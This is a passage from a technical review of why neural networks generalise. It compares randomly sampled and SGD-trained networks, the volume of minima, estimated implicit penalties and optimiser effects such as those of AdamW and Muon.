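| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow. The gap in points between random fits and trained networks shrank from 30 to 300 images in all 12 of their comparisons (three networks, two data sets, and full-batch or mini-batch training), but it widened again from 300 to 600 images in four of them. The last column shows that on MNIST, random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so the optimiser's relative advantage grew.

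The largest of these calculations took more than three weeks for 600 images and a network that is tiny by current standards. It is unknown whether the trend continues to 50,000 images. The hypothesis as stated concerns only networks that fit their training data perfectly, so it doesn't cover language models that can't fit all their training text.

### Comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether SGD reaches each function as often as random sampling would. For a training set S and a function f that fits it, they compared two probabilities:

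- P_B(f|S) is the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit S. In the tiny network it is 83 per cent for (1, 0) and 17 per cent for (0, 2).
- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training from a random start ends at f.

To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each two-class task and stopped each one after the first epoch in which it made no training errors. They identified a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test inputs. With 100 test inputs there are about 10³⁰ possible lists of labels, so if all lists were equally likely, a million networks would almost certainly all produce different lists. They estimated P_B with a Gaussian process.

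The two probabilities agreed well for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on images, film reviews and radar data. They also agreed for Adam and other adaptive optimisers. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training set, and the few functions with high probability had low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise and that SGD has only second-order effects.

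This is the strongest evidence for the volume hypothesis under ordinary training methods, but it is limited because the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. Very wide networks tend to train in the lazy regime, so we should expect some agreement between them and the Gaussian process. Narrower networks that learn features could depart further from the prior. Mingard and colleagues also found small but measurable differences between optimisers. Changing the batch size altered the probabilities under Adam, and changing the learning rate could compensate, as expected from the noise scale.

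### The volume of trained solutions

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses "volume hypothesis" in a second sense, for the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of neighbourhoods mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. The solutions with the largest volumes need not be the ones that generalise best.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that minima that generalise well are often not the largest. They measured the volume around a trained network by moving its weights in 500 random directions until the training loss reached 0.1. If r is the distance travelled and the network has N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ. In a network with a million weights, a radius 1 per cent larger gives a volume about 10⁴³²¹ times larger. Solutions can therefore differ enormously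 in volume, but a single direction with an unusually large r can dominate the estimate.

One experiment compared networks trained on different amounts of MNIST by measuring their volumes with the training loss on the smallest set, which contained 60 images. A network trained on those 60 images had 67.5 per cent test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7 per cent. Both fitted the 60 images, but the more accurate network had a far smaller volume. Solutions that fit the 60 images and generalise very well therefore exist, but they are sharp, and training on 60 images never reached them.

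More data makes these solutions easier to reach by shrinking the alternatives. Each new example rules out some weight settings, and the large-volume solutions that fitted only the small set disappear first. On MNIST the radius fell roughly as D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training examples, so a thousandfold increase in data reduced it by a factor of about 3.6. Most sharp solutions still generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples, even about 3 per cent as many as the original examples, training reached solutions that had noticeably smaller volumes and generalised poorly.

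In two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, training sometimes found a solution with a smaller volume than one found with a larger training set. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small solutions may together take up more volume than a few large ones. This is possible, but they did not count the solutions, and the argument makes the hypothesis hard to refute. During grokking, volume fell steadily while test accuracy rose, whereas Ting Han's group had found that a different measure, relative flatness, predicted when networks begin to generalise.

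### Estimating the bias of the training procedure

Sampling requires networks small enough to count, so another approach is to estimate the bias of a real training run. Rudoler and colleagues do this by matching the gradient of a candidate penalty to the loss gradient that remains at the end of training.

Suppose training stops early at weights (2, 1), where the gradient of the loss is (−0.4, −0.1). A penalty of ½λ‖w‖² has gradient λ(2, 1), which comes closest to cancelling the loss gradient when λ = 0.18. The two gradients then sum to (−0.04, 0.08), so the penalty accounts for 95 per cent of the squared length of the loss gradient. A high percentage does not prove that the penalty describes what training does. For a stricter test, Rudoler and colleagues remove the feature under study, such as dropout, retrain with the estimated penalty in its place and check whether the weights come out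 the same. The estimates also become unstable when two candidate penalties have nearly parallel gradients.

Under squared error, the method estimates a penalty of zero at any exact fit, because the gradient of the loss is zero there and leaves nothing for a penalty to cancel. This would happen even in linear regression, where gradient descent from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The method is therefore better suited to studying early stopping and dropout than to explaining why training reaches one perfect fit rather than another.

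### Where the optimiser still matters

An explanation based only on the architecture and the data predicts the same outcome for every optimiser. It cannot explain why Muon failed on unseen pairs of domains when SGD succeeded with the same network, or why large starting weights lowered SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points in Peleg and Hein's experiment. It is fair to call these effects "second order" if the comparison is with a network that has memorised random labels, but they are what matters to an engineer choosing between two methods that both generalise.

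The optimiser can also have effects that test accuracy does not show. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared small networks sampled from the weight space with networks trained by AdamW on modular arithmetic, and then made both memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 per cent, so in this case AdamW had reached a more fragile solution than the typical one. The sampled networks had a higher effective rank in their attention and feed-forward layers, which may have protected what they had already learned.
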